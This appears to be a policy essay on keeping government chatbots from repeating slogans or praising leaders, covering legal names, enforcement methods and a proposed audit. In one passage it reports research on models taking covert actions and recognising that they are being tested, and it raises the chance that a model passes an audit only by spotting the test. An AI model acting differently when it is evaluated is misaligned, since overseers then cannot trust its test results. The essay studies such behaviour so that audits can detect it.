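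Flagging a slogan helps only if somebody then decides whether to keep it. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's June 2026 guidelines for officials who use chatbots, recommends naming one person responsible for what a team accepts from the chatbot. That person keeps a short record of what they accepted or challenged, and a colleague checks it. The guidelines are about how chatbots frame policy choices, but the same record could show who kept a party slogan after the assistant had flagged it. It would also partly close the gap in the Mexican ruling, under which nobody may be responsible for text that no official wrote. The extra work is hard to justify for every routine letter, and the guidelines exempt uses that can't affect an argument or a decision, such as copying figures into a table.

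### Names with different legal status

An assistant can't treat every politically charged name alike, because some are law and others aren't.

| Name | Status in the United States | What a federal assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | A term in a federal statute | The name, where the user needs it, and "the account" after that |
| Department of War | A secondary title under a 2025 executive order | "Department of Defense", with the other title where it helps |
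| Gulf of America | The federal government's official name since 2025 | The official name, with "Gulf of Mexico" once beside it |

Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children that Congress created in a 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts*. Section 530A of the Internal Revenue Code, reproduced by CounselStack, defines a "Trump account" as a kind of individual retirement account. The Treasury uses the same term in its draft regulations (Federal Register, 2026). So the leader's name is part of the legal title, as in the fictional President Vale Pension Guarantee.

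Suppose a mother asks whether her baby, born in March 2026, will get the $1,000 she has heard about. A good reply is "Your baby should qualify if he or she is a US citizen. The Treasury pays $1,000 into a Trump Account for children born from 2025 to 2028. It may have opened the account automatically, but you still have to claim the money. The programme's official website explains how." The reply uses the name "Trump Account" because a neutral substitute, such as "the federal children's investment scheme", would make the website and the app harder for her to find.

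The official site already contains the more obvious bad reply. *The American Dream Starts Now*, the United States government's home page for the programme, has a search-engine description that offers the accounts "courtesy of President Donald J. Trump". But the $1,000 comes from the Treasury, under a law that Congress passed. The page also mixes a photograph of Trump and a quotation from him with useful facts about who qualifies and how much parents can add each year. Leaving out press releases and speeches, as GOV.UK Chat seems to do, wouldn't help, because the praise is on the page that explains the benefit.

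Excluding news would still help with other text. A parent who wants to claim $1,000 doesn't need to read that the accounts are the president's "signature" programme or "one of the fastest-growing wealth-building programs in American history", as the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (1 December 2026) called them.

A reply without praise can still be wrong. The Congressional Research Service's overview recorded that the Treasury did not plan to open accounts automatically. According to Stoddard's *How to claim your child's Trump Account* (2026), the Treasury had changed course by October 2026 and enrolled millions of children. PBS News' *Your child may be automatically enrolled in a Trump Account* (2026) warned parents that a child might have an account without their knowledge. An assistant that retrieved the older overview would give parents an outdated answer, even though the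 answer was neutral and came from an official source.

"Department of War" has a weaker legal basis. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Trump's order of September 2025 lets the Department of Defense use the title in public communications, ceremonies and documents that have no statutory role, but didn't change the legal name. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, other federal agencies must recognise the new title unless it would cause legal or international confusion. A federal assistant therefore can't treat the title as a mistake.

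Congress has moved towards making the change permanent. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*). The full Senate had not yet approved a bill, and no final law seems to have followed by early December.

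If someone asks which name is correct, a good reply is "The legal name is the Department of Defense. A 2025 executive order also lets it use the title Department of War, so you may see both. In a legal document, the legal name is the safer choice." A bad reply is "It is the Department of War, a name that shows our enemies we are ready to fight." This closely follows the White House's argument for the change, which the user didn't ask for. "There is no Department of War" would also be bad, since the user may have a letter with that title on it. If Congress changes the name, the assistant should start using the new one on the day the law takes effect, whatever its developers think of it.

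The name "Gulf of America" has a different status again. An executive order of 20 January 2025 required the Interior Secretary to rename the area, which it defined as the US continental shelf up to the boundaries with Mexico and Cuba. The new name then went into the federal database of place names. The order binds federal agencies but not Mexico, which still calls the whole sea the Gulf of Mexico.

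An American government assistant answering a question about offshore fishing could write "the Gulf of America (also known as the Gulf of Mexico)" the first time and "the Gulf" after that. It shouldn't add that the new name honours American greatness, or that most of the world ignores it, unless the user asks about the dispute. A Mexican government assistant would use "Gulf of Mexico" and mention the American name only where it helped. Both would be following the rule, because each would be using its own government's official name.

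### An elected government's own words

A government could object that it won an election on its programme and may describe that programme as it likes. American law and the British rules for press officers both allow this to some extent. Voters also have to know who is responsible for a policy before they can reward or punish anyone for it, so an assistant that never credited anybody might make elections work slightly worse.

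Under the rule, ministers can still use slogans in speeches, staff can use the assistant to draft them, and any citizen can ask who introduced a policy. The rule restricts only credit that nobody asked for, in replies to people who need a service. Such credit is a poor guide for voters because governments usually volunteer it for good news. President Vale's officials are unlikely to want the president's name on refusals and delays as well, which would make the credit informative.

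The objection is stronger for ordinary policy vocabulary. A government may call a new charge a "contribution" while its opponents call it a tax. If the law uses "contribution", the assistant has to as well, even though the word favors the government. If the next government changes the law, the assistant's wording will change too.

### Silence as a political choice

Some critics would say that leaving out a slogan is also a political act. An assistant that writes "the pension" instead of "President Vale's historic pension" takes away credit that Vale's supporters think the president has earned. A contested name may have no neutral alternative. One side prefers "Department of War" and the other prefers "Department of Defense", and using both every time would be tiresome.

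That is largely true of names, and the rule doesn't solve the problem. It uses legal status as the tie-breaker, which favours whichever party controls the legislature. But anyone can check legal status, and the tie-breaker would work against the same party after a defeat.

The argument is weaker when applied to praise. If the assistant leaves out "historic", the pensioner still learns everything she needs to claim her money. The government loses some publicity, but so will every later government, provided the assistant treats them alike. The criticism would be fair if the assistant left out only one party's slogans.

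An agency could also apply the rule too strictly. An assistant that refused to name the president when asked who signed a decree, or hid that a popular scheme began under the current government, would be withholding information to look neutral. The requirement to report claims when asked is meant to prevent this.

### States that do not separate party and state

Parts of the rule make little sense in China, or in the UAE, which has no parties. An assistant for Chinese officials can't usefully flag the ruling party's slogans as partisan when the party directs the state. It may also be unable to set out the evidence against a political claim, or to judge China's current leader as freely as a foreign one.

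The ban on adding slogans to service answers still makes sense because it doesn't depend on elections. Like using legal names and labelling required wording, it helps someone such as the farmer claiming a subsidy tell the conditions from political messages. In China, an official could defend all three by citing the rule on business scope.

Where an assistant can't lawfully discuss the evidence against a slogan, it can still quote the slogan, name its source and tell the user that it can't say more about it. This falls well short of an honest answer to a political question, but it is better than presenting the slogan as the assistant's own view.

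A company that supplies models to such governments could treat these parts as a minimum. It shouldn't then describe the result as impartial.

### Putting the rule in the system prompt

An agency that rents a model from a company can't choose the model's training data, but it can usually write the system prompt. The rule is short enough to fit there, along with good and bad replies like those above. The examples matter because an assistant told only to "avoid politics" might refuse the question about drug prices or drop the name Trump Accounts. The prompt should also include an instruction for pages that mix facts with praise, such as "If a source page praises or thanks a leader, leave that out and keep the facts the user needs."

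System prompts can change how a model handles politics, but not always reliably. Changing the instructions made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments of 2025, but in the eight-week American experiment of 2026, the chatbot seldom raised basic income as instructed, partly because the subject rarely fitted the conversation. An instruction to leave something out may be easier to follow, but none of these experiments tested that. A separate check on finished answers, like GOV.UK Chat's, could catch slogans that appear despite the prompt. The software could then have the model redraft the answer instead of blocking it.

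If the rule is only in the prompt, anyone who controls the prompt can remove it. An official could replace it with "mention the President's pension reform when relevant", for example. A prompt also doesn't change what the model learned in training, so a slant that appears only in some languages may remain despite an instruction written and tested in English.

### Fine-tuning on example replies

Developers can also train the model on replies that follow the rule. If they pair these with replies that break it, they can use direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The pairs should cover leaders of different parties and countries, or the model may learn to be careful about only one president. Some preferred replies should name the leader, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the name altogether.

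Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 showed that a fairly small amount of further training can shift a model's political answers, and that the size of the shift varies by language. An agency that serves people in several languages should therefore include training examples in all of them. But the experiment added a slant, and removing one may be harder. The results can also be inconsistent, as they were with Gab's Arya.

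Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove political leanings. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the training data of three open models with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. They collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, with varied wording. The positions in the data and the answers matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The pattern was present in most of the models before fine-tuning and persisted afterwards.

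A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the data caused the answers. The fine-tuning data also leaned the same way as the rest of the training data. In the first set of fine-tuning examples for one model, OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. Ceron and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to assume that routine fine-tuning will remove a model's political lean, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning designed to remove it would fail.

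Fine-tuning can't keep up with changes in the law. A model trained to write "Department of Defense" will need correcting if Congress passes the defence bill, so facts about names belong in documents the assistant can search. Fine-tuning is also harder to inspect than a prompt.

### Training against a written rule

A developer can train a model on the text of the rule rather than only on examples. The model writes an answer, a person or another model grades it against the rule, and the developer uses the grades to adjust the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their published behaviour rules in training. In principle, a model trained this way should handle new cases better, because if it has learned why "courtesy of the president" breaks the rule, it might also recognise that "a gift from our leader" does.

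The clearest recent evidence comes from work on covert action by AI models, such as hiding information from users. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported training models to reason about written principles against such behaviour. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explains part of the improvement. A model trained on the rule about slogans could also behave well in an audit because it recognises the test.

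The evidence on political favouritism is less encouraging. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions. Yet in the 2026 tests of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was more favourable to China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Nobody has published results for the same model without the constitution, so we can't tell whether it reduced the gap. It evidently didn't eliminate the gap, and a grader with the same slant as the model might not detect it.

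A written rule also doesn't settle which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. Both companies train their models to follow most instructions from the organisations that use them. A model could learn the ban on praise and still thank President Vale in every answer because the agency's system prompt required it. The company would have to train the model to rank the ban above the agency's instructions, or at least to label the required sentence. Few agencies could do this training themselves, so they depend on the company being willing to do it.

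### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove political text before training a model on it. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this with Russian state propaganda when it built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages that anyone can download. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first used blacklists to remove websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the European Union. The team then examined the remaining Russian text and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material.

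They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The blacklists probably missed copies of propaganda on other websites, a problem Waight and colleagues also found with Chinese official text. Deleting whole topics catches more of these copies, but it also removes honest Russian writing about the war and ordinary Russian history. TildeOpen may therefore answer questions about these subjects less well in Russian, although it can still learn about them from text in its other languages.

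It isn't clear how much the filter changed the model's political answers. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and reported that TildeOpen made far fewer language errors than leading competing models in some smaller languages. Those results show that a model can work well after such filtering, but the tests didn't cover its answers about Russia or Ukraine. To test the effect fairly, researchers could train the same model with and without the deleted documents and compare the political answers.

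Filtering conflicts with one part of the draft rule, because a model that has never seen a slogan can't explain where it came from and may not recognise it in a retrieved page. Developers could keep some examples labelled with their source, but somebody would have to write the labels.

Tilde was also filtering a hostile foreign government's propaganda, and Latvian officials had good reason to support that work. A government would probably be less willing to filter praise of itself. Much of that praise is also on the same pages as the facts citizens need. A filter that deleted every page thanking the president would have removed the Trump Accounts site, including its explanation of who can get the $1,000.

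## How to test an assistant for slogans and favour to leaders

An agency that puts the draft rule into a prompt, or pays a company to train a model on it, still has to test whether its assistant follows the rule. AI companies and governments already test models for political bias. Their tests mostly compare left with right or look for a foreign government's views. None of the tests described below counts how often an assistant thanks a president when answering questions about pensions, but anyone designing such a test can learn from their methods and some of their mistakes.

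### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, which OpenAI took from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. On border policy, the neutral question is how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angry conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

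GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, angry ones produced more, and angry liberal ones produced the most.

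Giving a political opinion as the model's own is close to voicing a slogan, so a strict grader might well object to "Thanks to President Vale". But OpenAI's test would rarely elicit such a sentence, because its questions are about political and cultural issues, not how to claim a benefit. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, so the test can't catch slogans from retrieved pages.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. It would be a poor predictor of bias in a government assistant, which can add praise of a leader even to an answer about parking.

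Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a paired-prompt test, in which a model receives two requests for the same kind of help from opposing positions and its answers are compared. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that included essays, stories, jokes and analysis, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

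| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic checked whether the choice of grader mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, since both may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a disagreement over Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

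Members of the public can also be graders. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Such perceptions are a weak measure of accuracy, because people can dislike a true answer, but they are a better measure of whether a sentence reads as promotion.

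All these models are now several generations old, so the methods matter more than the scores. The scores would also be hard to apply to a government assistant. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its Claude.ai service, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, and found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Anthropic still described relying on training reinforced by that prompt in its account of preparations for the 2026 midterm elections. An agency that builds on Claude writes its own prompt and, according to a footnote to the 2025 test, needn't follow the same standards.

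### Why a left-right test can miss praise of a leader

Suppose a tester asks an assistant for an essay in favour of President Vale's pension reform and another against it. The assistant writes two equally thorough essays, and both begin by thanking the president for making pensions a national priority. A grader who compares the essays' depth and evidence would find them even-handed, because the thanks appear in both and make no difference to the comparison.

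An assistant could also praise whoever is in office, left or right. Over ten years and two changes of government, it would look balanced between the parties even though it had favoured the incumbent every day. In a country with one party or none, a tester cannot compare how the assistant treats parties of the left and right.

Academic researchers have measured favour to leaders more directly by giving models opinion surveys thousands of times and comparing their ratings of named democratic and authoritarian leaders. But these ratings don't reliably show whether an assistant will promote a leader when people use it for government services. A model that rates a president 8 out of 10 may never mention the president to someone renewing a passport. A model with no discernible opinion will praise the president in every reply if its system prompt includes that instruction.

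### The American test for Chinese party narratives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, tests models by asking them questions about China and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer agrees with. The September 2025 version had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

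CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it tested, though the rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. CAISI had added questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

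CAISI's test is closer to what an agency needs than a left-right comparison, because it checks answers for a list of official messages. However, CAISI calls the score a measure of censorship, a weakness that an agency could easily copy. Repeating a talking point and refusing to answer can occur separately and have different causes, so they need separate counts.

The published results stop there. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and reported on its abilities and costs, but not on party narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers hacking, biology and security but not propaganda. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August asking whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

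The most recent broad test is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. It put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five languages, and scored the answers from −1 to +1. Some Chinese models criticised their government frankly. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused, and showed their lean by endorsing official positions.

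Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed their scores, sometimes a great deal, and made them more likely to reason about what the tester expected. Ozerov also found that some models became more favourable to China when their system prompt said they were working for a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States. So an agency should test with ordinary questions, free-form answers and the system prompt its assistant uses.

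Ozerov also gave the models routine tasks that touched on politics only slightly. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, although nobody had asked for a view on Taiwan. This is about the closest published test to the case of an assistant adding a slogan to an answer about pensions.

CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found the same pattern in answers about other countries. Some Chinese models, when asked about human rights or the opposition in another country, stopped discussing that country and recited China's positions. CEIAS reports that Kimi did this in about a third of answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an example from an Estonian report. DeepSeek's answer to a question about the atrocities in the Ukrainian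 town of Bucha included the unprompted statement that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

An agency has to test the finished assistant, because the base model's score is not enough to predict what an assistant built on it will do. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, derived from it, that said the evidence showed they existed. In Ozerov's results, some retrained models leaned less towards China but slipped back at times.

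### Grok and Elon Musk

A test can show that an assistant praises someone but may not show why. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that in November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. It also said it would have chosen him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft and that he would make "a better communist than Joseph Stalin."

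A week earlier, Anthropic had published its score of 96% for Grok 4. The praise for Musk came from a newer version, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a comparison of left and right would not have caught the praise, because ranking Musk above LeBron James isn't a position on a political issue such as healthcare.

Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked it. Some users were surely trying to get ridiculous answers once they saw the first ones. But MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out that one of the questions, about the single greatest person in modern history, didn't mention Musk. xAI deleted many of the posts, and replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Engadget asked why.

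Outsiders could at least read Grok's system prompt. According to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI regularly published the prompts for its products, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems. In February 2025, this openness let users notice a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer told them the company had removed the line as soon as they pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved.

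The published prompts were little help in November. The text xAI had released in July discouraged flattery by telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI had added that line after Grok 4 was found to consult Musk's opinions before answering. According to The Decoder (2025), a developer commented in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This suggests xAI thought at least part of the problem came from the model's training, which people can't inspect by reading the prompt.

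Readers also couldn't be sure that the published prompt was the one in use. In July, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison looked for one of the instructions xAI quoted and couldn't find it in the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI publishing its prompts by hand.

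The timing favours another explanation, because xAI had released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, three days before Musk's post, according to the encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)*. Training may have made the new version more agreeable or more favourable to its maker. A hidden instruction could also be the cause, as could a search that returned posts by Musk's many admirers on X, which he owns. xAI could have told these causes apart by asking the same questions of the previous version, the new version without its prompt, and the new version with search switched off. If it ran these tests, it hasn't published the results.

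In September 2025 the General Services Administration had already agreed to let each federal agency buy 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. An agency's version could have had a different prompt and settings from the one on X, so the public posts didn't show whether it would praise Musk too. Agencies had good reason to find out, because Musk owned the vendor and had led the government's cost-cutting effort until that May. The list of names in a test should therefore include the people who own and run the company that supplies the model.

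### A test in four parts

The following design borrows from all of these tests. Like the draft rule, it is a proposal that no agency has tried.

| Part | What the tester changes | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Service answers | Nothing | Answers with a slogan, praise or blame that the user didn't ask for |
| Leaders' names | The leader in the question | Pairs in which one leader gets the kinder answer |
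| Languages | The language of the question | Slogans in each language, and pairs in which one language gets the kinder answer |
| Retrieved documents | Plain pages for pages with slogans added | Answers that repeat the added slogan |

Before asking the assistant anything, the tester has to write down what counts as a slogan or as favour to a leader. Under the draft rule, "courtesy of President Donald J. Trump" counts. "Trump Account" doesn't count in an answer about Trump Accounts, because it is a legal name, and neither does a slogan that the user asked about. Two people should judge a sample of answers independently to see whether the definition works. If they often disagree, the definition needs more examples.

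#### Counting slogans in ordinary answers

The tester asks the assistant 400 questions, with each type roughly as common as it is in real use. The sample should include refused claims, late payments and deaths as well as new benefits, or the tester will miss an assistant that connects the president only with good news. The tester starts a new conversation for each question.

Suppose 12 of the 400 answers contain a slogan. The observed rate is 3%, but another 400 questions would probably give a slightly different number. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate. With n answers, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its limits are

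(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.03 and n = 400, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. The agency can be fairly confident that it has a problem, but much less sure how large the problem is.

If a test finds no slogans in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, the chance that all 400 answers would be clean is 0.9925 to the power of 400, or about 5%. GOV.UK Chat received over 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks in the app, and a rate of 0.75% across that many answers would mean more than 110 with slogans. The upper limit after a clean test is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so an agency that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean answers.

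These figures assume 400 different questions. Asking 40 questions ten times each also produces 400 answers, but one page that thanks the president could then put a slogan in ten of them, so the real uncertainty would be much larger than the formula gives.

A language model can do most of the grading, as it did for OpenAI and Anthropic, but its errors matter when slogans are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would add about four false positives to the 12 real slogans. People should read every flagged answer, a few dozen at most, and a random sample of the rest in case the model missed polite praise.

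#### Swapping leaders' names

Next, the tester asks pairs of questions that differ only in the leader. For example, the tester might ask "Did President Vale lower drug prices?" and then ask the same question about Vale's predecessor, President Lund. AlgorithmWatch did something similar when it changed which politician a request was addressed to, and the research in Albergotti's July article used 152 pairs in which one question named China and the other was a control.

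Real leaders have different records, so a fair assistant may give different answers about them. If prices fell under Vale and rose under Lund, a more favourable answer about Vale is correct. The tester can control for this by supplying the same facts about both leaders. For example, the tester might write a short document in which a president's bus subsidy cut fares by 4% and ran six weeks late, then put Vale's name in one copy and Lund's in the other. Both answers should mention the fares and the delay. A third copy with a made-up name shows how the assistant treats a leader with no real record. The invented policy should be minor and ordinary, because a model might recognise a major invented reform as false.

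Graders then see each pair with the names hidden and choose the kinder answer, or call it a tie. Suppose they find 150 ties in 200 pairs, and Vale gets the kinder answer in 35 of the other 50. If the assistant had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in a hundred tests. A split of 30 to 20 could easily happen by chance.

The tester should add some open questions, such as "Who should I thank for my pension?" and "Who has done most for this city?", and count how often each person is named. Swapping names wouldn't have caught Grok's answer about the greatest person in history, because that question had no name to swap.

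#### Swapping languages

Waight and colleagues found that models describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Ozerov found the same pattern in newer models, with a much larger difference for Chinese models than for American ones. Ozerov also found slightly more favourable answers in the simplified characters used in mainland China than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. CEIAS found significant insertions of party framing in 24% of answers in English and 59% in another language.

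An agency that serves people in two languages should run the full slogan count in both. The sample should not be smaller for the language with fewer speakers, because even 100 answers without a slogan are consistent with a true rate of about 3%. To compare tone, the tester can translate the answers into one language, as Waight and colleagues did, and should report the level for each language as well as the gap between them.

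#### Swapping the documents

The last part tests retrieval, which OpenAI left out. The tester takes 100 ordinary guidance pages and makes a copy of each with one added sentence of praise. The assistant answers the same question from both versions.

Testers can use real official text that praises a leader. For example, CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek results, which include a test for party propaganda, quotes a statement by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that begins "Thanks to President Trump's AI Action Plan". An assistant that searched the page for those results could easily repeat the thanks to the president along with them.

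The results help to find the cause. If the assistant repeats the praise in 30 answers from the altered pages and adds none to answers from the plain ones, the slogans come from retrieval, and the agency can clean up its pages or check finished answers more strictly. If it praises the president about as often from plain pages, the cause is the system prompt or the model. Running the plain pages again without the agency's instructions should show which. Only xAI could make this kind of comparison for Grok.

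Some of the altered pages should praise the opposition, because an assistant that removes only the opposition's slogans is biased even if its answers are usually free of slogans. The tester should also check that the answers keep the useful facts. An assistant should not pass if it avoids the praise by refusing to answer or by leaving out a deadline in the next sentence of the page.

### What an auditor needs to see

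Anyone who can use a public assistant, including journalists and researchers, can already count slogans, swap names and swap languages, within any limit the service sets on the number of questions. Outsiders can't swap the documents without a test copy of the assistant, and they can't use a staff-facing assistant. AlgorithmWatch's imitation of officials' prompts is a sensible method for them, but it tests a model without the instructions and documents a ministry has added.

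An auditor needs three kinds of record to explain a result. The most obvious is the system prompt, which the auditor should copy from the running system, given what Willison found about xAI's published versions. Even a prompt published in good faith may be incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute, Willison noted that Anthropic's published prompt leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

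Logs of real conversations contain people's questions and the assistant's answers. Using those questions makes the sample of 400 realistic. The logs also contain details of people's debts, illnesses and immigration problems, so an agency can remove names and numbers and let the auditor read a random sample on its premises. The agency should also record which pages the software retrieved for each answer, so that people can later trace where a sentence came from.

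The change record is the least familiar but may be the most useful. It lists every edit to the prompt, the filters, the search index and the model version, with the time and the person responsible. When America.gov stopped overnight from discussing the 2020 election, such a list would have shown within minutes whether anyone had changed a setting. It would also show whether an official had added the president's pension reform to the prompt a month before an election and removed it the day after.

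Outsiders can get some of this through freedom of information laws. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used a request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. But requests are slow, and agencies can refuse them. The GOV.UK team's argument that publishing its prompts would help attackers is a plausible ground for refusal, but it doesn't justify withholding the prompts from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The budget office's memo already lets American agencies ask vendors for system prompts and bias test results, but it doesn't give outsiders the same right.

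The agency should count slogans every month or so, and again after any change to the model or the prompt, because the count takes little work and can catch accidents early. A national audit office is a better choice for the full test, since such offices usually report to the legislature and already handle confidential records. In the United States that would be the Government Accountability Office, which has been deciding what counts as self-aggrandising publicity since the 1950s. The best time for a full test is a few months before an election, early enough for the agency to fix any problems.

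### Testing only for rivals' slogans

Governments have so far looked harder for other governments' propaganda than for their own. The US State and Commerce Departments scored Chinese models on how closely they followed Beijing's talking points, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in this way and to publish the results as appropriate. No published CAISI test measures how often American models repeat the White House's talking points.

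China's tests have the opposite bias. China Media Project (2025) describes two Chinese benchmarks with sections on the party's political theory, including multiple-choice questions on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A model scores higher for knowing the official answer. The same sentence about Chinese democracy could raise a model's score on these benchmarks and lower it on CAISI's test.

There is a case for testing foreign models separately, because a government has good reason to worry about a rival's influence on software its officials use. A weaker argument is that officials may know their own government's slogans well enough to notice them without a test, since they see those phrases every day and can easily overlook them. They also have less reason to complain about their own government's slogans than about a rival's.

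Testers can fix this by balancing the list of phrases, adding one from the home government for each foreign talking point and one from the opposition for each of the governing party's slogans. CAISI could keep its method and add questions about inflation, drug prices and the 2020 election, using the White House's claims as the talking points. The opposition should be able to add phrases to the list, since it will recognise the government's slogans faster than others will.

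The government also must not control whether the results are published. CAISI's results on Chinese propaganda stopped appearing even though they concerned a rival and an official plan had called for them. Results that embarrassed the president would be far more likely to go unpublished. An audit office would reduce this risk if it reported on a fixed date and released and replaced its questions after each round. Releasing the old questions lets outsiders repeat the test, and replacing them makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass.
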